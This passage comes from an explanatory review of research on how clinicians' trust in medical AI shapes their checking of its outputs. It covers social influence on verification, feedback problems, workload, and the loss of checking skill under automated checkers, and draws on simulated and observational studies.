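Colleagues' behaviour made a much larger difference. Biswas added to the model a social influence that made using the AI unchecked more attractive when a person's neighbours did so. With a poor AI and hard tasks, people verified 29% of the time without this influence and 0.2% of the time when it was strongest. Verification fell gradually as the influence increased.

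Biswas then tried to reverse the decline, starting from 4% verification. Cutting the effort of checking by three-quarters raised verification only to 12%, while letting people see their neighbours verify raised it to 100%. However, the simulation made the pull towards verifying more than three times as strong as the pull towards not verifying. When all of a person's neighbours verified, that pull was worth as much as getting the answer right. Biswas notes that weaker versions brought only a partial recovery. These results therefore don't establish that hospitals should publicise good examples instead of reducing workload.

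The failing heart-sound AI and the missing thyroid reminders in Boston both fit the idea that people can't correct their trust in a system unless they discover its errors. But feedback isn't always enough. Holland and Neyedli gave feedback after every trial, and participants' trust still did not follow the aid's reliability.

None of these studies let participants watch one another, so they cannot test the social part of the model. Biswas did not fit it to data either. The model also keeps the quality of the AI constant, so it doesn't cover a tool that develops a fault or a vendor that repairs one. It measures time in tasks instead of days. If that is realistic, trust would change faster in a busy department than in a quiet one.

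An earlier model shows that poor feedback can lead to too much overruling as well as too much trust. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, consider a doctor who supervises a machine that recommends whether to perform biopsies. The doctor finds out whether the machine was right only if a biopsy is done. Under some conditions, the doctor never makes up their mind about the machine, regularly overruling it without deciding to ignore it. In other cases, the doctor wrongly comes to believe that the machine is better. Similarly, a doctor who sends home a patient with a missed pneumothorax gets no result to learn from.

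### Workload as an influence on trust

The checking-time formula keeps workload and trust separate, but one may affect the other. *Conceptualizing Clinicians’ Trust in Artificial Intelligence as a Function of Their Expertise* (Shamszare, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a conceptual model of how clinicians' trust changes with their expertise and workload, the difficulty of the diagnosis, the accuracy of the AI and what happens to the patient.

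In the formula, checking time depends only on the ratio of q to c. If a busy clinic doubled the cost of a doctor's time but also made the doctor think the AI was wrong twice as often, checking time would not change. The US survey that Mertz and colleagues summarise linked workload to distrust, so some offset is plausible, but nobody has shown that workload affects belief this strongly.

The link between accuracy and trust has mixed support. Nurses in the vignette experiment trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, but the physicians' trust in the heart-sound AI hardly fell as it failed. Clinicians may judge a single recommendation by how plausible it looks without revising their opinion of the whole system. If so, a model of trust in the system would need to account for how they combine these judgements and whether they find out what happened to the patient. Shamszare and colleagues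 are therefore right to include patient outcomes, even though hospitals often fail to report them to the doctor who made the decision.

### Losing the skill to check

Clinicians may also check badly because they are out of practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that pays to maintain its staff's skill at finding errors, while an automated checker looks for the same errors. The better the checker, the less the staff's skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation supports less practice and the skill declines.

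Their illustration compares organisations with weaker and stronger automated checkers after each checker has worked for a long time without interruption.

| Automated checker | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

These results are simulated, not measured. The simulated managers foresee the loss of skill when they decide how much practice to support, so Gan and Gan point out that a weak reserve "need not reflect complacency". The stronger checker still lowers the organisation's total expected cost, but it leaves patients badly protected when it fails.

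In the checking-time formula, lost skill would appear as a lower a. Checking time may therefore help distinguish lost skill from lost willingness. Doctors who trust the AI more should check for less time and miss more errors. Doctors who have become slower at finding errors should also miss more, but they may check for longer, as in the earlier example where a was halved. If they became slow enough, however, checking would no longer be worth the time.

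The closest evidence of this loss in clinicians comes from colonoscopy. Gan and Gan cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After hospitals introduced AI-assisted detection, the adenoma detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Because the study was observational, the fall could also reflect less effort or a different mix of patients.

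None of the checking experiments lasted long enough to show a loss of skill. The heart-sound results conflict with a different assumption, that people combine their own evidence with the checker's, because the physicians did worse than the AI alone in the first ten recordings. Gan and Gan's model omits automation bias and other misuse of a working checker, though they propose tests that would reveal such misuse.

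Retraining staff after a fault appears may be too late. If skill falls by 10% each period and new training takes four periods to take effect, the organisation must start with 37% more skill than it needs. Accepting more false alarms helps immediately. In the simulation, when the organisation with the best checker raised its tolerated false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%, its detection rate at the start of an interruption rose from 21.5% to 50.6%. A hospital could, for example, send more doubtful X-rays for a second reading as soon as it learns of a fault, if it has enough radiologists to read them.

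Nuclear regulators deal with the problem by requiring practice. To keep a licence active, a US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations could similarly require a minimum amount of checking without automated help, along with regular tests on cases with known answers.
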